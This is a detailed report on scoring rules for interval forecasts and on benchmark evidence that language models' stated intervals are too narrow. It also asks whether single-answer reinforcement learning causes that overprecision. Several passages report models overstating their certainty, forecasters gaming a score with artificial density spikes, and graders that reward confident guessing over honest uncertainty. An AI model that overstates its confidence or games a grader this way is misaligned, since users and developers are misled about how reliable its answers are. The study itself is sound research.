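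Suppose the forecaster has the same normal belief as before, with a median of 100, a 50% interval of 89.9 to 110.1 and the 80% interval of 80.8 to 119.2. If the actual value is 130, the weighted interval score is 21.8. About 3.6 of this comes from the width of the intervals and the rest from forecasting too low. Bracher and colleagues consider this split an advantage because it shows whether a forecaster's intervals are too wide or in the wrong place.

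As the number of intervals grows, the weighted interval score approaches the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which applies to a whole distribution. For every possible value, the CRPS takes the difference between the forecast probability that the outcome is at or below that value and what happened (1 if it was, 0 if it wasn't). It squares these differences and adds them up over the whole scale. For the normal belief and an outcome of 130, the CRPS is also 21.8, so two intervals and a median already gave a close approximation.

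Suppose the permit arrives in week 24. The table gave an 80% probability that it would arrive by week 16, so the eight weeks between then and its arrival add 8 × 0.8², or 5.1, to the CRPS. The full CRPS is 6.8 weeks, in the same unit as the quantity being forecast.

For a single number, the CRPS reduces to the absolute error, so Gneiting and Raftery recommend it as a direct way to compare point forecasts with probabilistic ones. If the permit arrives in week 24, the answer "12 weeks" scores 12 and the full distribution scores 6.8. If it arrives in week 12, the single number scores a perfect 0 and the distribution scores 1.2. On average, the distribution scores 3.5 weeks and the best single number scores 4.7.

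That 1.2-week difference is the gain from reporting the uncertainty, if the probabilities are right. The gain arises partly because the CRPS treats "12 weeks" as a claim of complete certainty, which the assistant may not intend. The gain also doesn't measure how useful the extra information is to the homeowner.

### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score depends only on the probability that the forecast gave to the actual value. As a penalty, it is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. If the permit arrives in week 10, which had a probability of 0.35, the penalty is 1.05. If it arrives in week 24, which had a probability of 0.15, the penalty is 1.90. For a continuous quantity, the score uses the forecast's probability density at the actual value instead.

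Statisticians disagree about whether a score should ignore the probability a forecast puts far from the true value. Gneiting and Raftery report Bernardo's argument that it should, and his proof that the logarithmic score is essentially the only proper score that does. Meteorologists have argued that a forecast deserves some credit for a near miss, which the logarithmic score does not give. The simplified table gives no probability to week 20, so if the permit arrived then, the logarithmic penalty would be infinite, while the CRPS would be only 4.4 weeks.

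The logarithmic score is therefore very sensitive to rare, badly missed outcomes. For a normal distribution, its penalty grows with the square of the distance from the mean, while the CRPS grows roughly in proportion to the distance for large misses. In the air-pressure forecasts, multiplying the spread by 2.41 gave the best logarithmic score, and multiplying it by 1.62 gave the best CRPS. Gneiting and Raftery attribute the 2.41 to cases in which the five model runs almost agreed and were wrong. An insurer might want such sensitivity, but in a large test it could let a few freak results decide the ranking.

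If an assistant reports only one interval, the logarithmic score can't be computed without guessing the shape of the distribution, because the interval doesn't give a probability for every value. Forecasters can also game the score when they submit smooth densities but outcomes fall on known values, such as whole numbers. In a 2005 forecasting competition, they could improve their scores by putting artificially tall, thin spikes of density on the possible answers.

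Formulas that look similar can fail much more seriously. Gneiting and Raftery also scored the air-pressure forecasts by the density at the actual value, without taking the logarithm, and by the probability within one millibar of it. Neither score is proper. They were best when the spread was multiplied by 0.05 and 0.02 respectively, which reduces the forecasts almost to single numbers. The spread was already too small, so using these scores to adjust the forecasts would have made them much more overprecise. Developers who use such a score as a training reward risk the same problem.

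### Questions on very different scales

The interval score is in the units of the answer, so if a test of an AI assistant averages the scores for a question about a national population and one about a percentage, the percentage question would hardly affect the result. An interval of 4.5 million to 5 million people has a width of 500,000, while an interval of 2% to 4% has a width of 2.

Qin and Andriushchenko avoid this by taking the logarithm of the bounds and of the true value before computing the interval score. On a logarithmic scale, an interval's width depends only on the ratio between its bounds, so "50 to 100" and "50 million to 100 million" both have a width of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2.

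The score remains proper because taking logarithms preserves the order of values. If there is a 90% chance that the permit takes less than 24 weeks, there is also a 90% chance that the logarithm of its time is less than the logarithm of 24. The best bounds are still the same quantiles, and this is also true of a logarithmic version of pinball loss that Gneiting gives. The mean does change, so using squared error on logarithms would move the best single answer for the permit from 15.3 weeks to about 14.

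Logarithms also make the lower bound matter more. If an interval runs from 1 to 1,000, raising the lower bound to 10 barely changes the ordinary width but reduces the logarithmic width by a third. The forum post *A Proper Scoring Rule for Confidence Intervals* recommends logarithms for this reason.

Other tests ask for answers on a logarithmic scale. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) used estimation problems such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, and recorded each answer as a power of ten. The answer to the pennies question is 13, meaning about 10 trillion. An interval of 12 to 14 has a width of 2, although the number of pennies at its upper bound is 100 times the number at its lower bound. Because these answers are whole numbers, an honest interval may cover more than its nominal level, as with counts. Scores from the two tests are not comparable,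 since one unit on Epstein and colleagues' scale is a factor of ten, or 2.3 units on the natural-log scale that Qin and Andriushchenko use.

Zero and negative numbers have no logarithm, so logarithms don't work for questions about quantities such as a company's profit, a change in employment or a winter temperature in Celsius. Even for a quantity that can't be negative, such as the number of deaths in a storm, a lower bound of zero would make the interval infinitely wide on a log scale. Test designers have to score such questions separately or change how they ask them.

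Another problem is that a single very large miss can greatly raise the average score. At the 90% level, missing by a factor of ten adds 46 to the score, because 2/α is 20 and the natural logarithm of 10 is 2.3. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with intervals whose upper bound is twice the lower bound, and 99 contain the true value. If the last one misses by a factor of ten, the average score rises from 0.69 to 1.15. If the model confuses millions with billions and misses by a factor of 1,000, the average rises from 0.69 to 2.07.

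Mistakes like this can come from the question as well as the model. One of the example questions Qin and Andriushchenko print is how much climate finance developed countries have agreed to provide each year by 2035. The listed answer is 300, meaning 300 billion dollars, but the printed question doesn't include a unit. If the prompt didn't include one either, a model that answered "250 billion to 350 billion dollars" could be graded as wrong by a factor of almost a billion, which would add about 410 to its score for that question. Coverage would count the same answer as one ordinary miss. When a model has a poor average on a logarithmic scale but reasonable coverage, its largest misses are therefore worth checking before concluding that its intervals are generally bad.

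## How often do language models' intervals contain the true value?

Language models' intervals usually contain the true value less often than the stated probability implies. When 11 models gave 90% intervals for questions about the news, the best model's intervals contained the true value 79% of the time. On estimation puzzles, three smaller models gave 99% intervals that contained the listed answer only about 65% of the time. There are exceptions, and AI forecasting systems have recently matched professional forecasters in tournaments that include numerical questions.

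### Forecasts of news events

Qin and Andriushchenko generated the 1,000 news questions from articles. In the main version of their test, each model could search about 320,000 articles from January to August 2025 before giving a 90% interval for a value that became known later. Every model's intervals contained the true value less than 90% of the time. The paper gives exact figures for eight models.

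| Model | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.5% |

On 1,000 questions, the share of a calibrated model's 90% intervals that contain the true value would rarely differ from 90% by more than two percentage points, so chance is very unlikely to explain any of these gaps. Calibrated intervals would miss the true value 10% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro's missed it about twice that often, and DeepSeek V3.2's almost four times that often.

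Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally did better than their predecessors, but some gains were small. GPT-5.4 beat GPT-5.1 by 0.7 points, and GPT-5.1 had the better interval score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a poor interval score for its coverage, which Qin and Andriushchenko attribute to wide intervals that still missed about a third of the answers.

Longer reasoning usually helped. In a version without search, the models received only the question and some background, and coverage varied with reasoning effort.

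| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | not available | 65.0% |

GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had higher coverage without search than with it at every effort level. Qin and Andriushchenko report that search helped overall, mostly for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Stronger models that find a relevant figure in an article may narrow their intervals more than the improvement in their forecasts justifies, but the test wasn't designed to check this.

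Coverage also fell as models searched more, from about 86% after one round to 65% after five, probably because models keep searching when a question is hard. Even on questions that needed only one round, coverage was below 90%.

Coverage was lowest for large numbers. When the true answer was between 1 and 10, most models' intervals contained it more than 80% of the time. When it was above 100,000, most models' intervals contained it less than 65% of the time, and several models' less than 50%. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that models struggle with scale. Some of the decline could come from grouping questions by their true answers, which forecasters don't know in advance. Questions with very large answers include a disproportionate number whose answers were higher than expected, so even a calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals might cover less than 90% of them. This effect is probably small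 here, because forecasters can usually tell in advance whether an answer will be as small as a percentage or as large as a national population.

Qin and Andriushchenko also found that models gave wider intervals when their estimates were further off, which would mean that the models partly recognize hard questions. But the comparison divides both the width and the error by the true value, which by itself creates a link between them. For example, if the true value is 100, an estimate of 100 with an interval of 80 to 120 has a relative error of 0 and a relative width of 0.4. If the true value is 10, the relative error is 9 and the relative width is 4. A model that never adjusted its intervals to the difficulty of the question could therefore show the same trend.

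### Asking for a higher confidence level

A model's 99% intervals should be wider than its 90% intervals. Epstein and colleagues tested this on 500 estimation problems from the Science Olympiad, a US school competition, with small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained the listed answer 63% of the time at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. On average, the three models' 99% intervals contained the answer about 65% of the time, so they missed it about 35 times as often as they should have.

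The format of the test may explain some of this flatness. Both bounds had to be whole powers of ten, so a model could widen an interval only by moving a bound by at least a factor of ten. The models also had to answer within 256 tokens, which left little room for reasoning. But the restriction to powers of ten should push an honest forecaster's coverage above the nominal level, which makes the shortfall look worse.

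In *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) found the same flatness over a wider range of confidence levels. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini almost 7,000 questions with numerical answers and asked for intervals at five levels from 60% to 95%. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's coverage when it reasoned step by step.

| Questions | 60% requested | 80% requested | 95% requested |
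|---|---|---|---|
| Company finances | 19.8% | 20.3% | 21.5% |
| Medicine | 66.9% | 67.7% | 68.5% |
| General knowledge | 81.2% | 80.9% | 79.6% |

On general knowledge questions, the model's 60% intervals contained the true value more than 60% of the time, and its 95% intervals did so less than 95% of the time. When GPT-3.5-turbo answered without step-by-step reasoning, its coverage also varied little between confidence levels, staying at about 6% for finance, 48% for medicine and 59% for general knowledge.

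The finance figures are so low partly because the questions are about specific company reports, and the prompt that Bahaj and colleagues describe contains only the question. A model that never saw the report would often have no way to know the answer. It should then give a very wide interval, so coverage of 20% is still overprecise, but it is weak evidence of how the model would do if given the report.

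Bahaj and colleagues also found almost no correlation between an interval's length and the requested confidence level. This is weaker evidence than the flat coverage, because the general-knowledge answers run from −128 to almost 10 trillion and the intervals for the largest answers dominate the calculation. The correlation would be close to zero even if the model doubled every interval when asked for more certainty. However, they report that measures of relative length support their conclusion.

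Qin and Andriushchenko asked three newer models, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals. All three gave wider intervals at higher levels, but at every level the intervals contained the true value less often than requested, and the shortfall grew as the level rose.

### Wider intervals that don't cover more

In *Predictive Credit*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to forecast how a change to a machine-learning experiment, such as training for more rounds, would affect its result. They sent their main requests to DeepSeek V4 Pro and asked for 80% intervals. Over 144 experiments on 24 public datasets, the intervals contained the actual change in the result only 45.8% to 53.5% of the time, depending on what else the prompt contained.

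In one version, the prompt included a structured explanation of why the change should work. The intervals became 21% wider on average, but coverage was 49.3%, compared with 51.4% without the explanation. More than half of the explanations were empty, so this is a poor test of whether a good explanation helps. Still, it shows that average width can rise without any gain in coverage.

The mismatch was larger in a separate set of 120 simulated experiments. For one measure of error, the explanations made the average interval more than nine times as wide, but coverage rose only from 48.8% to 51.3%. This could happen if a few intervals became extremely wide and most hardly changed.

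The 144 experiments were hard to predict. The model, which Ning and colleagues ran at low reasoning effort, made point forecasts about as accurate as always answering "no change". A forecaster can still be calibrated on hard questions by giving wide intervals, but the model didn't do so.

### Could wrong answer keys explain the shortfall?

When the listed answer is wrong, a model can lose credit for a good interval. The estimation test by Epstein and colleagues lists 10 trillion as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. The state covers about 119,000 square kilometers and a penny is 19 millimeters across, so it would take about 330 trillion pennies even in a simple square grid. An interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion would be right but would count as a miss.

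The three sample questions from the news test also raise doubts. One is about the silver market's supply deficit in 2025, and its listed answer is 117.6 million ounces. The questions resolved by January 2026, when full-year figures were unlikely to be complete, so that answer is probably an estimate. The climate finance question is about a goal that countries had already set in November 2024, and the third question is about deaths in an earlier air crash.

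Questions about settled facts probably raise coverage more often than they lower it, because a model can find the answer in an article. They would lower it mainly when early reports were wrong, as early death tolls often are. If the test contains many questions about settled facts, coverage on its genuine forecasts may be even lower than the published figures.

Wrong listed answers lower coverage, and they could account for Gemini 3.1 Pro's whole shortfall, but not for every model's. Gemini 3.1 Pro's intervals contained 79.1% of the listed answers. A perfectly calibrated model would get the same score if about 12% of the listed answers were so wrong that no sensible interval would contain them. Leaving those questions out would raise GPT-5.4's coverage to about 86%, Claude Sonnet 4.5's to 77% and DeepSeek V3.2's to 70%. At most 20.9% of the listed answers can be that wrong, because all the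 models answered the same questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro's intervals contained the rest. Even at that limit, DeepSeek V3.2's coverage would rise to only 78%.

The interval scores suggest that errors of scale matter too. GPT-5.4 averaged 7.32 on the logarithmic scale and missed about a quarter of the answers. If the upper bound of its typical interval was twice the lower bound, the missed answers were beyond the nearer bound by an average factor of almost four. For a calibrated forecaster with intervals of the same width, whose beliefs formed a bell curve on that scale, missed answers would be only about 9% beyond the nearer bound on average.

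A few huge errors could produce this average. If the answers to 16 of the 1,000 questions were expressed in billions and the model wrote out the full numbers, those 16 errors would account for the whole excess. The prompt includes an instruction to use the units in each question's resolution criteria, which should prevent most such mismatches if the criteria include a unit.

### Ranges that models are too cautious about

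In the lifespan test by Michael and colleagues, models stated the probability that a person's age at death fell within a fixed range around a guessed age. They overestimated this probability for narrow ranges and underestimated it for wide ones. For a range of one year on either side of the guess, they stated an average probability of 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. For 20 years on either side, they stated 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%.

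Both errors arise when stated confidence changes too little from one question to the next. Michael and colleagues measured this by calculating how fast overconfidence grows as questions get harder. A result near 0 means that stated confidence falls about as fast as the chance of being right, and a result near 1 means that it hardly changes. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996. The chat models averaged 0.73 and the reasoning models 0.17.

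If a model gives nearly the same interval whatever confidence level researchers request, the interval will be too wide for 60% and too narrow for 95%, as GPT-4o-mini's were on general knowledge. Whether the model looks overconfident or underconfident then depends partly on the level requested. Most of the other tests in which researchers set the level used 80% or more, where overconfidence is easiest to find.

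The lifespan test may also have been unusually easy. Models may have learned the right probabilities in training because life tables are public, whereas no comparable table is published for a town's building permits.

People make similar mistakes, tending to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call this pattern, which also appeared in the lifespan test, the hard-easy effect. According to Michael and colleagues, it can arise without vanity or wishful thinking, because confidence is a noisy guide to accuracy and so changes less than accuracy does when questions get harder.

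Psychologists typically find that people's intervals are too narrow. Bahaj and colleagues call this the most robust form of human overconfidence and cite Alpert and Raiffa's 1982 study for the method of asking people to put a range around their best guess. But people can do much better on a familiar task. The Denver weather forecasters' intervals, for example, contained the true value about as often as intended. The forecasters were experienced, forecast the same quantity every day, and soon learned whether they had been right. An assistant answering a stranger's question about a permit has none of these advantages.

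### Does a model see only part of its distribution?

Epstein and colleagues propose a "perception tunnel" to explain the flat coverage. In their account, the evidence available to a model supports a full distribution of answers, but each time someone asks, the model uses only one continuous slice of that distribution, at a random position, and treats it as the whole. It then reports the correct interval for that slice.

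If the slice holds a share β (beta) of the total probability, the reported interval holds:

β × nominal level

With β at 0.65, the theory gives these predictions for GPT-4o-mini.

| Level requested | Predicted coverage | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 58.5% | 63% |
| 95% | 61.8% | 59% |
| 99% | 64.4% | 64% |

Chance could move each actual figure by about four points, so the fit is reasonable. The theory also explains why coverage stays at about 65% even when the model is asked for near certainty, since the model can't include values it doesn't have access to.

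For GPT-5.1 and the two other models that answered the news questions at several levels, the gap between the stated level and actual coverage grew at higher levels. This also fits the theory, and it is harder to explain if a model's belief is simply a bell curve that is too narrow. If the curve's standard deviation were 70% of the correct one, coverage would fall short by 17 points at the 80% level but by only 12 points at the 95% level.

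Other results contradict the theory. If the full distribution is accurate, coverage cannot exceed the nominal level, because β is at most 1. Yet GPT-4o-mini, the model in the table above, covered 81% of the general-knowledge answers when prompted for 60%. In the lifespan test, a model that used only some of the possible ages should normally overstate the chance that a wide range contains the true age, but the models understated it.

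Even where the formula fits, the perception tunnel isn't the only possible explanation. A forecaster would also have coverage of 0.65 times the nominal level if its intervals were perfectly calibrated on 65% of questions and always missed on the other 35%, because of a misunderstanding, a missing fact or a bad answer key.

The size of the misses can help separate the two explanations. At the 99% level, GPT-4o-mini's average interval score was 237.57, and each power of ten outside the interval adds 200 points. Since it missed 36% of the answers, its misses must have averaged about three powers of ten, a factor of 1,000. If its intervals had left out only the tails of a sound distribution, the misses should have been smaller, unless the distribution was extremely wide. Some answers in the test are as large as 10 to the power of 100, so a few very large misses may have raised the average. Either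 way, the errors look more like the result of questions the model couldn't answer than of intervals that cut off the tails.

Epstein and colleagues also suggest that once a model has written out one line of argument, it may stop considering answers that another line would have reached. If this were the main problem, more reasoning should lower coverage. But Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose by seven points between low and high effort, and step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o-mini's average coverage on general knowledge from 68% to 80%. The idea could still hold for short answers, since longer reasoning may let a model check several arguments.

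### How can bots match professional forecasters?

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs a tournament series called FutureEval in which AI bots compete with each other and with ten professional forecasters. For numerical questions, forecasters submit full probability distributions. Metaculus combines the ten best bots into one team and the ten professionals into another, and compares the two teams on the same questions. A score above zero means the bots did better.

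| Tournament | All shared questions | Numerical questions only |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −23.2 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | +3.47 |

In summer 2026 the bots trailed by even less. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points per question over all question types, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie.

The numerical results come from 21 questions in each tournament, and Metaculus warns against giving them much weight. If scores on numerical questions varied as much as scores overall, chance could move the spring 2026 result by about eight points either way, so a lead of 3.47 doesn't show that the bots were better. The margin of error for 2025 would be about 19 points. The bots were probably behind then, and their improvement since is probably real.

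A team can outscore the professionals even if its intervals are too narrow, because the professionals' intervals could be too narrow as well. If both teams' 90% intervals contained the true value 75% of the time, the team whose forecasts were better centered would usually win. Profits from prediction markets don't establish calibration either. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports one founder's claim that an AI system turned $35 into $2 million in seven months of trading on these markets. Even if true, this would show only that the system forecast better than the people it traded against, and its intervals could still have been too narrow.

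Combining forecasts also makes intervals wider, because the combined forecast takes the disagreement between bots into account. Suppose one bot's forecast is a bell curve centered on 90 and another's is centered on 110, both with a standard deviation of 5. Their 80% intervals run from about 84 to 96 and from about 104 to 116. If the true value is 100, both miss. Metaculus averages the team members' probabilities, and the 80% interval of this average runs from about 86 to 114, which includes 100.

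Adding bots to a team helps only if they forecast well. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, compared with −0.26 for the top ten.

Alexander describes the usual design of the best bots as a "scaffold", a program that takes a standard model through a long research process. Metaculus' *FutureEval* page reports that winners used about 1.7 research sources on average, compared with one for other bots. Most winners also combined several forecasts for each question and corrected the results afterward.

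Metaculus's system also offers some protection against errors of scale. Numerical questions have a range in which forecasts should normally stay, and in 2025 the system rejected forecasts that put little or no probability inside it. Metaculus notes that bots were therefore not penalized for their very worst numerical forecasts. A forecast that confused millions with billions would ruin an average interval score, but it might never have been counted.

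Newer models explain much of the bots' progress since 2025, but not why bots do so much better in tournaments than in coverage tests. In spring 2026 Metaculus ran 65 bots of its own with the same basic prompt. The best of them used GPT-5.1 and finished in the top 20 of 173 bots, although that model's 90% intervals had covered only 74.6% of the answers to the news questions. A model can therefore rank well among forecasters while its intervals are much too narrow.

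Accurate point forecasts don't guarantee good intervals. *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models forecast the effects of changes to simulated data centers, power grids, roads and water networks. Claude Opus 4.8 reduced the error of a naive forecast by 72.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 70.0%, ahead of every specialized forecasting model. The specialized models gave nine quantiles for each value, but the language models gave only medians, because requests for many quantiles made their answers too long and badly formatted. The language models' "quantile" scores are therefore point scores. When conditions went beyond anything in the history, Claude Opus 4.8's improvement over the naive forecast fell from 84.8% to 50.3%. A forecaster should widen its intervals in those conditions, but medians can't show whether the model's uncertainty increased.

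Individual bots still trail the best people, though by less than before. Nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot in spring 2026, and four did in summer. A homeowner who asks an assistant about a permit usually gets one answer from one model, without other bots to widen the range or a system that rejects impossible values. The coverage tests resemble that situation more closely than the tournaments do.

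## Does training for single answers make models overprecise?

Training that rewards only single correct answers teaches a model to give one number, and nearly the same number each time someone asks. It may also make the model's intervals too narrow, but the evidence for that is indirect. No published experiment appears to have trained a model to give single numbers and then asked it for 80% or 90% intervals.

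### How the incentive works

Much of post-training is reinforcement learning. The model answers a question many times, a grader scores each answer, and training makes the highest-scoring answers more likely. For questions with a checkable answer, such as math problems, the grader is often a program that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) calls this the standard approach to training reasoning models.

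Suppose a developer trained an assistant this way on thousands of permits like the homeowner's. "10 weeks" would earn 0.35 points on average, because 35% of the permits take exactly that long, and "12 weeks" would earn 0.25. "10 to 24 weeks" would be right 95% of the time but earn nothing, because the program accepts only a single number, and "I'm not sure" would also earn nothing. The assistant would therefore learn to answer "10 weeks", the mode, without any sign of doubt. If any answer within two weeks of the truth counted as correct, "11 weeks" would earn 0.60 and a range would still earn 0, so the assistant would still learn to give a single number.

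Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that if a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, then "I don't know" is never the best response, however uncertain the model is, because a guess with any chance of being right has an expected score above 0. They also examined ten popular benchmarks, the tests that developers use to compare models, and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". On such tests, a model that always guesses will outrank an equally knowledgeable one that sometimes answers "I don't know". They illustrate the resulting style with a model that answers a question about a date with "September 30" rather than "Sometime in autumn".

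Kalai and colleagues write about invented facts, not forecasts, and they argue from incentives rather than an experiment. Their proof covers only refusals to answer. Unlike a refusal, a range can be right or wrong, so its score depends on whether the grader accepts ranges.

A grader that accepts ranges too readily creates the opposite problem, because it teaches the assistant to give enormous ones. If the grader gave a point for any range that contained the true value, "10 to 24 weeks" would earn 0.95 points on average, but "0 to 1,000 weeks" would earn the full point.

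Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing mistakes by t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the question. At a threshold of 50%, a mistake loses one point. "10 weeks", with a 35% chance of being marked correct, would then average −0.30 points, so the assistant would do better to answer "I don't know" and score 0. This removes the reward for guessing, but it doesn't produce useful intervals, since "0 to 1,000 weeks" would still get full marks from a grader that accepted ranges. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme ignores the size of an error. For numbers, the score has to depend on both the width of the range and how far the outcome falls outside it, as the interval score does.

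An assistant trained on single answers could be overprecise in several ways. It might give one number when a range would be more honest, repeat the same number every time although the outcome is uncertain, or write intervals that are too narrow when someone asks for them. The grader in the permit example scores the number, so it directly affects whether the assistant gives a number or a range, and how much its answers vary when the question is repeated. It never scores an interval, so any effect on the width of intervals must be indirect.

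### The form of the answer

Models can give fewer definite answers when training rewards them for expressing uncertainty. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes an experiment with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model that rarely declined to answer, even when it was wrong. The researchers gave it a point for a correct answer or for openly expressing uncertainty, and nothing for a wrong answer. After this training, the model declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a factual test. Among the questions it did answer, the share of correct answers rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. But it answered fewer questions correctly overall, about 18% compared with about 22% before.

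This reward has the same loophole as the one that favors "0 to 1,000 weeks", because a model could get every point by never answering. The trained model still attempted almost half of the questions. A developer can also make the reward for "I don't know" smaller than the reward for a correct answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adjusting the "I don't know" reward directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

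Developers also train models on human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which one they would prefer. Its predictions then serve as the reward. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested one open-source reward model on differently worded answers to questions about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average. Confident wording, such as "I'm 100% certain it's", scored 0.82, and hedged wording, such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's", scored −1.86.

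The human comparisons used to train that reward model showed a much weaker preference. Hedging appeared in 5.02% of the responses people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Confident wording was also slightly more common in rejected responses, at 2.95% against 2.72%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people were biased against uncertainty rather than in favor of confidence. In the permit example, people with these preferences would favor a plain "12 weeks" over both "definitely 12 weeks" and "maybe 12 weeks".

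Zhou and colleagues also compared versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 from before and after preference training. The earlier versions hedged more often than they expressed confidence, and the later versions did the reverse. These models date from 2023 or earlier, and developers may have changed their instructions to raters since then. The study also tested verbal expressions of confidence and doubt, not numerical ranges. People who dislike "maybe" might not mind "10 to 16 weeks", which, unlike "I'm not sure", is a direct answer.

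### The spread of repeated answers

If the homeowner asked an assistant the same question 100 times, the spread of the answers would give a rough measure of its uncertainty. Rewarding exact answers discourages that spread. An assistant whose answers followed the permit table would say "10 weeks" 35% of the time and "40 weeks" 5% of the time. Its spread would be exactly right, but it would earn only 0.25 points on average (0.35² + 0.25² + 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.05²), while an assistant that always answered "10 weeks" would earn 0.35.

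Under squared error, too, the best strategy is to repeat a single number. The assistant with the right spread would have an average squared error of 109, twice the 54.5 of an assistant that always answered 15.3 weeks.

Researchers have found this loss of variety in many kinds of reinforcement learning. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that it follows from maximizing the average reward on final answers, which would explain why it persists even when developers tune the training carefully. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) also argues that the problem doesn't depend on a particular algorithm. Developers commonly limit the loss of variety by penalizing a model for moving too far from its earlier version.

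*Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the permit example. Park and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-4B, another small open-weight model, to predict five quantities: the running time of code, the memory a program uses, and three properties of molecules. One version learned by imitating the correct numbers. Another learned by reinforcement learning that penalized each answer by its squared error. Park and colleagues then drew 32 answers to each question and used their spread to form 90% intervals.

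| Training method | Average gap between actual coverage and 90% (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Imitating the correct numbers | 15 |
| Squared-error penalty on each answer | 42 |
| Reward for the whole set of answers, based on the CRPS | 3 |

Coverage can exceed 90% by at most 10 points, so a 42-point gap must come mostly from intervals that were too narrow. If coverage fell short on all five quantities, it averaged about 48%. The narrow spread didn't reflect better predictions. On running times, for example, the average error was 0.012 milliseconds with the squared-error penalty and 0.013 with imitation.

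The gaps in the table remained after Park and colleagues applied a correction that rescales the spread. When all 32 answers are identical, the spread is zero, and rescaling can't change it. This may be why the correction failed for the version trained on squared error.

This is good evidence that rewarding a model for single numbers can ruin the spread of its answers. It doesn't show what 90% interval the same model would have written if asked, and that interval can differ a lot from the spread of its answers. Epstein and colleagues compared the intervals GPT-4o-mini wrote with intervals they built from its token probabilities for possible answers.

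| Level requested | Coverage of written intervals | Coverage of intervals from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

After post-training, GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities still reflected much more uncertainty than its written intervals did, so a collapse in the spread of those probabilities can't fully explain why the written intervals were narrow. Intervals derived from the token probabilities had better interval scores than the written ones at the 95% and 99% levels, but a worse score at the 90% level (33.3 against 27.9).

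### The width of intervals on request

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in theory, a reward based only on the answer is biased toward neither overconfidence nor underconfidence. In the permit example, "10 weeks" scores 0.35 on average whether the assistant adds "I'm 35% sure" or "I'm 95% sure". By the same reasoning, if the grader checks only "10 weeks", adding an interval doesn't change the score, whether the interval is narrow or wide.

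Training a model on other things can still change how it states its confidence. Damani and colleagues measured this with copies of Qwen2.5-7B taken straight from pretraining. They trained one copy on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several passages, and another on 15,000 math problems. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, and they asked for a confidence level only after training. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between that confidence and the share of correct answers.

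| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy before and after | Calibration error before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 39.7%, 63.0% | 0.53, 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | Six other tests | 53.3%, 53.9% | 0.40, 0.46 |
| Math | Math | 56.1%, 72.9% | 0.39, 0.26 |
| Math | Five other tests | 47.8%, 52.5% | 0.45, 0.49 |

Damani and colleagues write that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration. Their results show that calibration error fell on the kind of question used in training, but support their claim for other kinds.

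Calibration error fell on HotpotQA because training made the model more accurate, not more cautious. The trained model was right 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 37 points, which is what it would get by claiming 100% confidence every time. Adding accuracy and calibration error in the same way implies an average confidence of about 93% before training. The trained model's stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. On the six other tests, the figures again imply stated confidence of about 100%, but accuracy hardly changed, so the extra confidence made calibration worse.

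Damani and colleagues tested only whether models state too much confidence in one answer, which is a different mistake from writing too narrow an interval. If training on single answers affects intervals in the same way, it would do the most harm on questions where it doesn't improve the model's accuracy. Forecasts could easily be among these, since practice on math problems teaches a model little about how long a town takes to issue permits.

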